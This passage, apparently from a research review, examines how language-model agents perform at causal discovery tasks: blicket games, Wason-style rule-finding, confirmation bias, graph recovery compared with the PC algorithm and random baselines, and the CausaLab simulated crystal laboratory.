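Observers had the same evidence as the people who chose the tests, yet considerably fewer of them found the blickets. Someone who chooses a test usually has a particular question in mind and gets an answer to it, while an observer may have been wondering about something else. Proposers, who thought up tests but saw the results of someone else's, did far worse than observers, so thinking up tests does not help by itself. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people benefit from seeing the outcome of the test they chose. The proposers' very low score may exaggerate this benefit, because they also had to keep their own ideas separate from the results they saw.

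Samiei and colleagues argue that adults' apparent trouble with AND rules comes largely from having to learn by watching. Their own figures support this only in part, because 69% of their observers still recognised the AND rule. In Lucas and colleagues' experiments, people also had to apply the rule to new objects based on ambiguous evidence, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies' results.

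It remains unknown whether choosing their own tests helps language models, because Samiei and colleagues ran them only in the active condition. They conclude that active experimenting is not enough for models to discover causes as people do. The low scores of deepseek-chat support that conclusion, but we can't tell from them how it would have done with the same evidence from someone else's tests. GX-Chen and colleagues' shared records provide more direct evidence. Given records of tests that the oracle had chosen, deepseek-reasoner did almost perfectly, so it evidently didn't need to choose the tests itself. However, the oracle's tests were also better than deepseek-reasoner's own, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing.

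Running the tests oneself may matter less for language models than for people. A person may pay less attention to a stranger's tests or forget them, but a model receives the whole record as text in either case. Evaluators could check this by giving each model the records of another model's games and comparing its answers with those of the model that played them.

### Where might the preference for OR come from?

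GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that language models pick up the preference from people, and call for research into whether human text causes the bias. Models train on text written mostly by adults, and then on adults' instructions and ratings, so they may absorb adults' habits of reasoning. *Chain versus common cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect support. The researchers asked people and three older models to judge the strength of causes. When they raised the setting that makes a model's answers more random, the models showed a bias similar to people's. The researchers take this as a sign that language use supports the bias.

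Another possible reason to favour OR is that OR systems are more common, which Lucas and colleagues think plausible. An intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm, for example, and a virus or a bacterium can cause a fever. None of these researchers has counted such cases, and the count would depend on what qualifies as a cause. A microwave oven needs both electricity and someone to press the button, which makes it an AND system, but most people take the electricity for granted. Four-year-olds also start out favouring OR, which suggests that ordinary experience can produce the preference without years of reading.

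If OR really is more common, a learner who faces ambiguous evidence should guess OR. If nine machines in ten follow an OR rule and the evidence fits both rules equally well, that guess will be right 90% of the time. Samiei and colleagues tested the models equally often under each rule, so the same guess would be right only half the time there. Some of the errors in these evaluations may therefore come from assumptions that would work well elsewhere.

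This defence has limits, because a prior matters less as evidence accumulates and makes no difference once every other explanation is impossible. In Lucas and colleagues' AND condition, a learner could hold on to the OR rule only by supposing that the machine sometimes failed or that its rule had changed. For example, a learner might start out 90% sure of OR, consider every set of blickets equally likely under each rule, and think the machine fails 30% of the time when it should light. One AND demonstration would lower this learner's confidence in OR to about 50%, and a second, with new objects, would lower it to about 11%. The adults in the second experiment saw two demonstrations, and three-quarters of them still denied that D was a blicket. Under the same assumptions, a learner who started out 99% sure of OR would still slightly favour it after both demonstrations, so the adults' answers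 make sense only if they began with an extremely strong preference for OR or had serious doubts about the machine.

Language models may have had similar doubts. GX-Chen and colleagues told them only that there was "some hidden rule", not that the machine was reliable or that the rule was either OR or AND. So a model might have been considering explanations that were not on the oracle's list. That could excuse some wrong answers based on the oracle's records, but not GPT-4o's false statement about what had lit the machine.

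GX-Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the OR and AND rules disappeared when they had the model list possible explanations and try to eliminate them, as expected if the preference works like a prior. The two accounts of the preference's origin are compatible, since human writing would describe more OR causes if the world contained more of them. Whatever its origin, the preference doesn't make failure on AND machines inevitable. Although gpt-5 was also trained on human text, it identified both the rule and the blickets in 22 of its 24 AND games.

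## Do agents test their guesses or confirm them?

In the failed trial described above, deepseek-reasoner concluded that object 7 could activate the blicket machine by itself, apparently without trying object 7 alone. Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse in people since 1960, mostly with a puzzle about numbers, and several groups have now given versions of the puzzle to language models. They usually call it confirmation bias, which here means choosing tests that should come out positive if one's current guess is right.

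### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The rule, which they had to discover, was any three numbers in increasing order. The students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they could continue, for up to 45 minutes in total.

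Most students first guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. A student with this guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. These answers don't help the student find the mistake, because every triple that goes up by two also fits the true rule, which allows any rising numbers. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help either, since both rules exclude it. The student needs a triple that breaks the guessed rule but still gets a "yes", such as 2, 4, 7.

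Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of triples incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number compatible with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no incompatible triples. The six also tried more triples before their first announcement (8 on average, against 3.7), so they had more evidence.

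Wason's scoring method matters for any comparison with language models. He compared each reason with the triple it was written for and with all later triples. One student, who found the rule in nine minutes, wrote that 8, 10, 12 were even numbers increasing in twos and that 2, 6, 10 were even numbers increasing in fours. All nine of her triples matched the reasons she gave for them. If we take those reasons as her guesses, she never tried a triple that would fail if her current guess were right. She still gets credit on Wason's index because her later triples did not fit her earlier reasons.

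### Language models play the game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a version of the task. Three are counted twice because they ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, which makes them work as reasoning models. Each episode starts with a triple of whole numbers that fits a hidden rule. The model states a guess at the rule, proposes a new triple, learns whether it fits, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It gets no feedback on its guesses.

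The 80 episodes used 16 hidden rules in four groups, with five starting triples per group. Every starting triple fits all four rules in its group, so the hidden rule for 97, 67, 37, for example, could be "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" or "contains a prime".

To classify a test, a separate language model translates the player's latest guess into a short Python function, and a program runs the function on the proposed triple. The test is compatible if the function returns True and incompatible if it returns False. A researcher checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The incompatible-to-compatible ratio is the total number of incompatible tests divided by the total number of compatible ones, excluding tests made after a model's first correct guess.

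| Model | Rules found, no thinking | Ratio | Rules found, thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | – | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

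Every ratio is below 1, so all the models ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. At a ratio of 0.14, about one test in eight is incompatible with the current guess. GPT-4o solved nine episodes, all with its first guess, before it had run any tests. In each of the other 71, it ran 45 tests without finding the rule.

Thinking raised the success of all three Qwen3 models and lowered their ratios. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that these gains did not come from reduced confirmation bias. The models may instead have drawn better conclusions from their results, or thought of better rules to begin with.

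The same researchers then gave nine of the eleven models 192 episodes of the blicket game. The machines had four or eight objects, two or three of them blickets, and followed an OR, AND or XOR rule. Under the XOR rule, the machine turns on when exactly one blicket is on it. The models had to name both the blickets and the rule. Success ranged from 11% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 80% for QwQ-32B, and the ratios ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Thinking helped less consistently here. The two smaller Qwen3 models improved with it, but Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 64% to 57%.

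In both games, models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

### When a positive test is the right test

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to calling this behaviour a bias. They call a test positive if the guess predicts a "yes" and negative if it predicts a "no". Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose the guess is "rises by 2":

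| True rule | The guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| any rising triple | too narrow | none | 2, 4, 7 (yes) |
| consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 (no) | none |
| three even numbers | partly right | 1, 3, 5 (no) | 4, 6, 2 (yes) |

Wason's puzzle falls in the top row, where positive tests can never refute the guess. Someone who doesn't know the true rule can't tell which row applies.

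Klayman and Ha argue that a positive test, which examines a case the guess picks out, is often more likely to refute a wrong guess than a negative test, which examines a case it doesn't. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a doctor's guess about who has it picks out 1% of people but is right about only half of them. Examining someone the guess picks out has a 50% chance of refuting it, while examining someone else has about a 0.5% chance, because the missed patients are among the other 99% of the population. In general, if the property and the guess each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess as a negative one. Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute it whenever p is less than one half.

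Another experiment used Wason's rule but labelled triples "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". People ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests of it too.

The objection applies to blickets. Deepseek-reasoner's guess that object 7 was enough to turn on the light was too broad, because the machine also needed object 5. Putting only object 7 on the machine would have refuted the guess. This is a positive test, since the guess predicts that the light will come on. No negative test could have refuted the guess, because without object 7 the light stays off under either explanation. The agent didn't run the positive test it needed, which would have counted as confirming in the ratio.

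Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that they follow Wason's design because their hidden rules are generally broad. Only some of the rules are broad. Seven in eight possible triples satisfy "at least one odd", while fewer than one in ten thousand satisfy "all cube numbers". Suppose the starting triple is 97, 67, 37 and the model next tries 97, 67, 38. If the model has guessed "all prime numbers" and the true rule is "contains a prime", this test is incompatible with the guess and refutes it. If the guess and the true rule are swapped, the same triple still refutes the guess but counts as compatible.

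A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that an experimenter is neutral. A player who picked triples at random would score about 0.14 with the guess "at least one odd" and about 500 with the guess "all prime numbers". The ratio shows whether models test triples that fit their guesses or triples that don't, but a low ratio is evidence of a poor strategy only when the guesses are too narrow. A better measure would be the share of tests that refute a wrong guess. This would be easy to calculate here because both the guesses and the hidden rules are available as short programs.

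### A game built to need negative tests

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) responds to the objection more fully. Its game replaces numbers with categories. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, when the hidden category is "animal". The player then proposes three items at a time and states its current guess with each test. The examples always come from a subcategory of the answer, so the first guess is usually too narrow and the player needs negative tests. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

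The researchers also had a language model label how each guess related to the true category. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns. The share of tests that refuted the current guess ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. This share was lower in models that ran more positive tests (rank correlation −0.94), so the share of positive tests is a reasonable measure of bad strategy in this game.

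Some newer models no longer favour positive tests. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, and it won 75% of its games, the highest win rate of the twelve models. Llama 4 Maverick won about a third of its games, with 82% positive tests. These percentages can't be compared directly with the ratios for the number game, because here a test counts as negative if the player expects any of the three items to fail. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the game so that negative tests would usually be best. A player that always tested outside its guess would therefore do well, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.2-Chat would switch to positive tests when its guess was too broad.

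### Three faults that look alike

People often use "confirmation bias" for three separate faults: repeating a test, testing only cases expected to give a positive result, and keeping a guess that the results have already ruled out. An agent can have any one of these faults without the others.

The clearest counts of repeated tests come from an older evaluation, *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which gave models up to 30 tests to find a rule about three numbers. The rules were deterministic, so repeating a test gave no new information. DeepSeek-v2.5-chat repeated more than a third of its tests, almost ten per game. OpenAI's o1-mini repeated a test about once in 17 games but found only 13 of the 50 rules, so repetition clearly wasn't what held it back. The incompatible-to-compatible ratio doesn't measure repetition, so an agent that kept testing the same triple would score very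 well if its guessed rule excluded that triple.

An agent may never repeat a test and still try only cases that it expects to fit its guess. One of Wason's students tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, each time to check her guess that the numbers went up by two. None of the answers gave her a reason to change her mind. The ratio and the share of positive tests measure this fault, with the reservations above.

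Keeping a refuted guess is a failure to respond to evidence, and it can happen even when the tests are good. Wason saw signs of this in students too. After he told them their rule was wrong, just over half of their next triples still fitted it, although some students may have been testing another feature. Three students announced the same rule again in different words.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives examples of language-model agents keeping their guesses despite contrary evidence in simulated research. One agent, running a simulation of atoms, mistook a directory for a file. It blamed the resulting trouble on the heating rate and revised none of its six hypotheses through three errors. Another proposed a molecular structure, noticed that the predicted signal didn't match the measured one, and submitted the structure anyway. These examples don't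 show how common the fault is. Researchers could measure it in the number game by checking each new guess against all the earlier triples and counting how often it contradicts an answer the model has already received.

### Does confirming cause the failures?

The correlation between the ratio and success comes from observing models play, so, like the record of rain and windscreen wipers, it can't show which causes which, or whether something else causes both. A more capable model may test its guesses more severely and also think of better rules, so its success may not come from its tests.

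The correlation also depends on which runs are compared. Jhaveri and colleagues calculated it separately for models with and without thinking, and included runs with prompts meant to change how the models tested. Pooling only the eleven results in the table above gives a rank correlation of about 0.1. Losing also affects the ratio directly, because all 45 tests from a lost episode count, but only those before the first correct guess count in a solved one. For Qwen3-8B with thinking, more than 90% of the tests counted in the ratio come from episodes it lost.

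Comparing each model's solved episodes with its own unsolved ones controls for differences between models. In the number game, ten models solved at least one episode after testing. Six of them had a higher ratio in their solved episodes, and four had a lower one. For example, QwQ-32B had a ratio of 0.66 in the episodes it solved and 0.31 in the others, while Qwen3-8B with thinking had 0.10 and 0.15.

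The pattern is stronger in Bertolazzi and colleagues' game, where 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in games it won and 50% in games it lost. But the hidden category may be a confounder, since an agent that can't generate the right kind of rule may lose however it tests. When the category was "artifact", models ran more positive tests and also lost more often, perhaps because they had trouble generating any category that covers both guitars and warships. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter.

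A further check by Jhaveri and colleagues suggests that having too few alternatives may itself lead models to run confirming tests. They gave the three Qwen3 models, with thinking on, a list of twelve possible rules and told them that each was equally likely. With this list, the models ran far more tests against their current guess. Their ratios rose from 0.14–0.19 in the main game to 0.55–1.00, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because this shorter game allowed only four tests. The correlation between ratio and success was still positive but modest, at 0.34.

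Stronger evidence about cause comes from changing how a model tests its guesses and seeing whether its success changes. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with prompts and fine-tuning. In the models with thinking, prompts that raised the ratio also raised success.

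## Can agents recover a whole causal graph, and do they beat standard algorithms?

On a blicket machine, every causal link points to the light, so an agent never has to work out the direction of a link. In a larger system, any variable might affect any other, so the agent has to find both the links and their directions. Evaluators can give an agent and a standard algorithm the same hidden graph and compare how much of it each recovers.

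### Scoring a graph

Suppose the hidden graph has four variables and four arrows: A → B, A → C, B → D and C → D. An agent submits five arrows: A → B, B → D, B → C, A → D and D → C. Only the first two are right. The agent's precision, the share of its arrows that are right, is 2/5. Its recall, the share of the true arrows that it found, is 2/4. Edge F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.44

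The arrow D → C earns nothing, even though C and D do have a link, because it points the wrong way.

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables that the agent got wrong. Here the agent reversed the arrow between C and D, missed the one between A and C, and added links between A and D and between B and C, so the SHD is 4. Leaving a true link without a direction also counts as one error.

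A more cautious agent might submit only B → D. Its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%, giving an F1 of 0.40. That is slightly worse than the first agent's F1, but its SHD of 3 would be better. An agent that submitted an empty graph would have an F1 of 0 and an SHD of 4, the same SHD as the agent with five arrows.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, two of its developers. As Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) explain in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, it starts with a link between every pair of variables, deletes the links that the data don't support, and then works out as many directions as it can. With plenty of data from the four-variable graph above, it would go as follows:

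1. Link every pair of variables, which makes six links.
2. Delete the link between any two variables that are unrelated. There are none here. Even B and C vary together, because both depend on A.
3. Delete the link between any two variables that are unrelated once a third is held fixed. B and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of A, so the link between them goes.
4. Do the same while holding two variables fixed. A affects D only through B and C, so the link between A and D goes as well.
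5. Look for colliders. B and C have no link to each other, but both have a link to D. Step 3 made them unrelated without holding D fixed, which would be impossible if D were their common cause or lay between them in a chain. The arrows must therefore meet at D: B → D ← C.
6. Use the arrows found so far to direct other links. If D had a link to a fifth variable that had none to B or C, it would have to point away from D, because otherwise step 5 would have found another collider.

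The links between A and B and between A and C remain undirected because the graph in which A causes both B and C is Markov equivalent to the chains B → A → C and C → A → B.

PC therefore needs a rule for choosing interventions. Deb and colleagues add a greedy rule that always picks the variable with the most undirected links, which here is A. The program sets A to 3 units above its usual average and checks whether the averages of B and C move by more than 0.5. It then directs both links from this one intervention, drawing an arrow from A to each neighbour whose average moved and an arrow to A from each neighbour whose average didn't.

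With enough data, PC finds everything that observation can determine, provided there are no hidden confounders and no influences that cancel out by coincidence. If A raised D through B by exactly as much as it lowered D through C, A and D would look unrelated at step 2, and PC would later get some directions wrong. Its independence tests also make mistakes when data are scarce.

### Agents against PC

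Deb and colleagues ran this comparison in September 2026 with two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their worlds are linear-Gaussian, which means each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise from a bell curve. The variables have uninformative names, so subject knowledge doesn't help.

For each world, the researchers computed the smallest set of interventions that would determine every edge direction left open by observation. The agent could make that many interventions, plus up to two extra at the easiest level, one at levels 1 to 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. Each intervention returned 10 to 25 new samples. There were eight worlds at each of six levels, the same for every method. The last four columns show average edge F1, in per cent.

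| Level | Variables | Arrows | Observations | PC + greedy | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 65.1 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 25 | 49.7 | 28.4 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 48.9 | 29.7 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 25 | 46.5 | 33.6 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 21.6 | 20.7 |
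| All | | | | 42.7 | 31.7 | 22.9 | 23.6 |

PC with the greedy rule beat Sonnet by 11 points overall, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). GPT-5.4 did no better than a program that drew graphs at random without using any data.

PC's score depended heavily on the amount of data. It fell to 15% at level 5, and Sonnet scored higher than PC at both levels with only 15 observations. Sonnet's score stayed between 28% and 37% at every level. At level 0, which had the smallest graph and the most data, Sonnet was only about a point above random. Each level had only eight worlds, so a difference at any single level is weak evidence.

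### Why random graphs score so high

The random program uses only the number of variables. It puts the variables in a random order, picks a number of arrows between zero and the maximum, and places that many at random, each pointing from an earlier variable to a later one.

At level 1, for example, five variables form ten pairs and six of the pairs have an arrow, so the density ρ (the share of pairs with an arrow) is 0.6. A random arrow has a 60% chance of falling on one of those six pairs and then a 50% chance of pointing the right way, so it has a 30% chance of being right. Random graphs have five arrows on average, and a graph with five would be expected to get 1.5 of them right. Its expected precision is therefore 30%, its recall 25% and its F1 about 27%.

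The same reasoning gives a general formula for a random graph with half of all possible arrows:

expected F1 = ρ ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Deb and colleagues fitted this formula to their measurements. Its estimate for level 1 is slightly too high, at 27% compared with a measured 24%, because the number of arrows varies and graphs with few arrows lower the average more than graphs with many arrows raise it. The formula gives 31% for level 0, where five of the six pairs have an arrow, and 14% for a world where only one pair in five does.

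The problem extends beyond this benchmark. In *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, Petersen (2024) derives exact formulas for scores that ignore direction. In one example, the true graph has eight of ten possible links, and random graphs with seven links reach a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75. Adding another link always raises the expected F1 of a random guess. Petersen therefore wants researchers to publish the score of random guessing next to their own results, as a negative control. Deb and colleagues tried sparser worlds, in which at most a third of the pairs had an arrow at every level except the easiest. The random score fell from 23.6% to 16.9%, but they haven't yet run the models on those worlds.

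### Too few arrows or too many wrong ones

The kinds of error differ in ways the overall F1 does not show. The "links" column below is an F1 score that ignores direction. The last row gives calculated results for an agent that submits nothing, so its SHD is the average number of true arrows.

| Method | Links (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC + greedy | 62.1 | 66.9 | 32.8 | 4.79 |
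| Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 19.3 | 9.27 |
| Random graphs | 46.6 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 8.18 |
| Empty graph | 0 | – | 0 | 6.83 |

PC and Sonnet found similar shares of the true arrows, but PC proposed few arrows and got most of them right, while about two-thirds of Sonnet's were wrong. SHD equals the number of true arrows, minus those the agent gets right, plus the links it adds where there are none. By this measure, both models did worse than an agent that submitted an empty graph. Sonnet's SHD of 7.25 means it added slightly more false links than correct arrows.

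The precision figures favor cautious methods. Random graphs average 35% only if a graph with no arrows counts as 100% precise, and would otherwise average about 29%. Some of PC's 66.9% may therefore come from worlds where it drew no arrows. SHD doesn't reward empty graphs in this way, and PC's lead over Sonnet is more certain on that measure (p < 0.0001).

Both models placed links nearly as well as PC did, but their main trouble was working out which way the links pointed. In a small side test, Deb and colleagues gave the models only the correlations between variables and each variable's spread, and told them to leave a link undirected when unsure. The models scored 67–74% for links and directed none of them.

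Dividing edge F1 by the links score roughly estimates how often a correctly placed link also pointed the right way. The result is 51% for random graphs, about what chance would give. It is 56% for Sonnet and 69% for PC with the greedy rule, even though PC left some links undirected.

### Interventions that did not help

Sonnet's edge F1 was higher from observations alone (36.1%) than with interventions (31.7%), and the same was true at five of the six levels. Deb and colleagues tested the difference at levels 2 and 5 and found that chance could explain it at both, so interventions may not have hurt Sonnet's performance. But they should have helped a great deal, since they raised PC's score from 13.6% to 42.7%. GPT-5.4's score barely changed with interventions (22.6% to 22.9%).

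PC's starting score was so low partly because it leaves a link undirected when observation can't settle the direction, and an undirected link adds nothing to edge F1. Sonnet picks a direction anyway, and some of its choices may have had a basis in the data. Each level has one noise setting, and a variable usually inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own, so effects tend to vary more than their causes. An agent could often find the right direction by pointing arrows towards the more variable quantity. PC can't use this difference because its tests use only correlations.

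The benchmark also has a score for how economically an agent uses its interventions:

efficiency = smallest sufficient number ÷ the larger of that number and the number used

If one intervention is enough, an agent that uses two scores 50%, while an agent that uses one or none scores 100%. At levels 4 and 5, the budget has no spare interventions, so every method automatically scores 100%. Sonnet averaged 97.9%, GPT-5.4 92.7% and PC 89.6%, almost the reverse of their ranking by SHD. When given statistical tools, the two models rarely intervened and scored 100%. A more useful measure would be the number of arrows an agent directed correctly per intervention.

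### How fair was the contest?

The worlds suited PC because they had no hidden confounders and the researchers excluded any in which influences nearly cancelled. They also suited the greedy rule, because every direct effect had a weight of at least 0.5. Raising a variable by 3 units would therefore normally move the variables it directly affects by at least 1.5, well above the rule's threshold of 0.5. The models had to choose their own intervention values and decide what counted as a change. A hidden common cause, or an intervention that only shifts a variable, as in Yang and colleagues' crystal laboratory, would have made PC's task harder.

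Deb and colleagues also tested only two models, each with one style of prompt, and they present the results as an audit of the benchmark. The results are good evidence that these two models, used in this way, do worse than a standard algorithm on problems designed to fit that algorithm, but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

### Earlier tests with easier experiments

Agents had already recovered whole graphs in a simpler world. *Auto-Discovery-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), first released in February 2025 as Auto-Bench, shows the agent a set of molecules, each in one of several states. The agent picks one molecule to intervene on, and any molecules that depend on it then change state, with no noise. After each intervention the agent proposes a graph. The episode ends when the graph is right or when the agent has used two interventions per molecule.

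GPT-4o succeeded in all 20 trials with three molecules and in 15% of trials with ten. Three other models of its generation never succeeded with ten. A later version of the paper added xAI's Grok-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved every ten-molecule graph in about 11 interventions.

An agent that intervened on each of the ten molecules in turn would also need about eleven interventions. The task therefore depends more on keeping records than on choosing experiments well. In a separate check, Chen, Lin and colleagues showed models a table of states and asked only which entries had changed from one row to the next. GPT-4o, told to give its reasons, got 91% of ten-row tables entirely right and none of the twenty-row ones. The scoring is also lenient. A graph counts as right if it correctly shows which molecules affect which others, directly or through intermediates, so the agent doesn't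 have to separate direct causes from indirect ones. Because the program stops the episode at the first right answer, the agent also never has to decide whether it has enough evidence.

In *IGDA* (Havrilla, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2025), the language model Llama-3-70B gets the names and descriptions of real variables but no measurements. It estimates whether each possible causal arrow between them exists and how confident it is, averaging over 16 answers. It then experiments on the arrows it is least confident about. Each experiment reveals whether the tested arrow exists, and the model then revises its estimates for other arrows that share a variable with the tested one.

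On seven published graphs of 8 to 30 variables, this method nearly always beat picking arrows at random, sometimes by as much as 0.5 in F1. It clearly beat GIT, a statistical method for choosing interventions, on two of the graphs and was competitive on the others where GIT could run. GIT started with 5,000 observations and did worse with less data. Smaller models with 8 billion parameters did worse than random on two graphs.

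The model's training data might have described the published graphs, so Havrilla and colleagues also tried a gene-regulation graph that appeared in July 2024, after the model's training had ended. The method still worked well. The training data may still have covered the genes themselves. That kind of knowledge is useful in practice, but the method depends on it, so we can't infer from these results how the model would do in Deb and colleagues' worlds, where the names mean nothing. The experiments are also unusually informative, because a real one seldom gives a certain answer about a single arrow.

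Researchers can also combine a language model with a statistical method. In *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to name likely root causes from descriptions of the variables, and intervene on those first. Once there are enough data for its estimates to be reliable, a numerical method such as GIT selects the remaining interventions. They report that the combination beat existing methods on four standard test networks. Those networks had been public for years, so here too parts of the answer may have been in the model's training data.

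### Newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 have roughly caught up with simple procedures on a related task that doesn't require recovering the whole graph. In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets 15 experiments to find out why a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has lost output. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and must recommend a fix, which counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

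| Method | Systems fixed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the best of 12 models | 53% |
| Rank controls by correlation with output, then test them | 51% |
| Run a causal discovery algorithm, then test | 46% |
| Random controls and doses | 13% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the correlation procedure by two points, or about one of the 54 systems in the test. The agents were at a disadvantage, though, because the procedures kept all their data in memory, while an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes and had to write code to retrieve earlier results.

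## Does a correct prediction show that the agent found the mechanism?

An agent can recommend a repair that works without knowing why it works. In ACED, Chen and colleagues also asked agents for a causal account: which signal indicates the hidden cause, which correlated signals are misleading, and whether each relevant control raises or lowers the output. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account. In their first runs, GPT-6 Astra recommended a working fix for 50% of the systems and also explained 41%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 39% and explained 17%. Yang and colleagues designed CausaLab, their crystal laboratory, to measure this gap by scoring the agent's prediction and its causal hypothesis separately.

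### An episode in the crystal laboratory

Each episode takes place on "Planet X", where crystals have properties such as temperature and radiation, and a resonance frequency that depends on some of them. A program draws a new causal graph and new equations every time, so the model can't have read the answer anywhere. In the standard worlds the equations are linear and have no random noise. A very small world might have these two:

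- Temperature := base + 2 × radiation
- Frequency := 50 + 3 × radiation + temperature

The base temperature differs from crystal to crystal, but the other numbers stay the same.

The agent starts with two records of earlier crystals, each listing the properties and the frequency. It then experiments on a crystal in a device called the manipulator, adjusting one property at a time and reading all the results. It can't adjust the frequency directly. In a world with k variables, counting the frequency, it can make at most 4(k − 1) interventions, or 12 for four variables and 24 for seven. Finally, it predicts the frequency of a second crystal in a reactor. It can read this crystal's other properties but can't experiment on it. Opening the reactor locks the manipulator, so the agent can't run more experiments after that.

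At every step the agent also records its notes, its data, its next experiment and its current hypothesis. The hypothesis must list the causal arrows and give a numerical equation for the frequency. A program compares the hypothesis with the hidden model.

The manipulator makes shift interventions, so a property's causes still affect it. If radiation is 20 and the agent sets the base temperature to 50, the temperature will read 50 + 2 × 20 = 90. If the agent then raises radiation to 30, the temperature will rise to 110. A hard intervention would have held it at 50 and hidden radiation's effect. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) showed how to learn a linear causal graph from shift interventions in at least three different experimental settings, even if nobody knows which variables shifted or by how much. CausaLab's agents have an easier problem because they choose the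 shifts themselves, and the instructions explain that they are adjusting a base value.

Without noise, shifting a property changes only that property and whatever is downstream of it, and the size of each change is exact. An agent that can adjust every property can therefore shift each one once and work out the whole graph and all its weights by algebra. A world with four variables would need three of the 12 allowed interventions.

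### Good predictions from incomplete graphs

The central result comes from worlds with six variables. The agent was GPT-5.2-high, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason at length.

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records, no interventions | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records and up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
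| No records, up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

With records alone, the agent predicted very well but recovered less than a third of the arrows. Every arrow it listed was correct, so "incomplete" describes its graph more accurately than "wrong", the word used on the project page, *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*. The agent identified all the direct causes of the frequency and their weights, and the missing arrows were all between other properties. Recall was the same with 5, 10 or 20 records, so the agent probably listed only the arrows into the frequency. Records often can't determine the direction of the rest, and the instructions told agents without interventions to state what remained ambiguous.

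The missing arrows don't affect the prediction, because the agent can read all the other properties of the reactor crystal. Suppose radiation is 20 and temperature is 70 in the small world above. The frequency is 50 + 3 × 20 + 70 = 180, whatever link the agent assumes between radiation and temperature. The hypotheses in this table fit the records equally well, but they predict different results from an intervention.

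| Link between the properties | Frequency now | Change if base radiation rises by 10 | Change if base temperature rises by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation raises temperature (true) | 180 | +50 | +10 |
| No link | 180 | +30 | +10 |
| Temperature raises radiation, by 0.5 per unit | 180 | +30 | +25 |

Someone who believed that radiation did not affect temperature would add about 17 units of radiation to raise the frequency by 50. The frequency would actually rise by about 83, because the added radiation would also raise the temperature.

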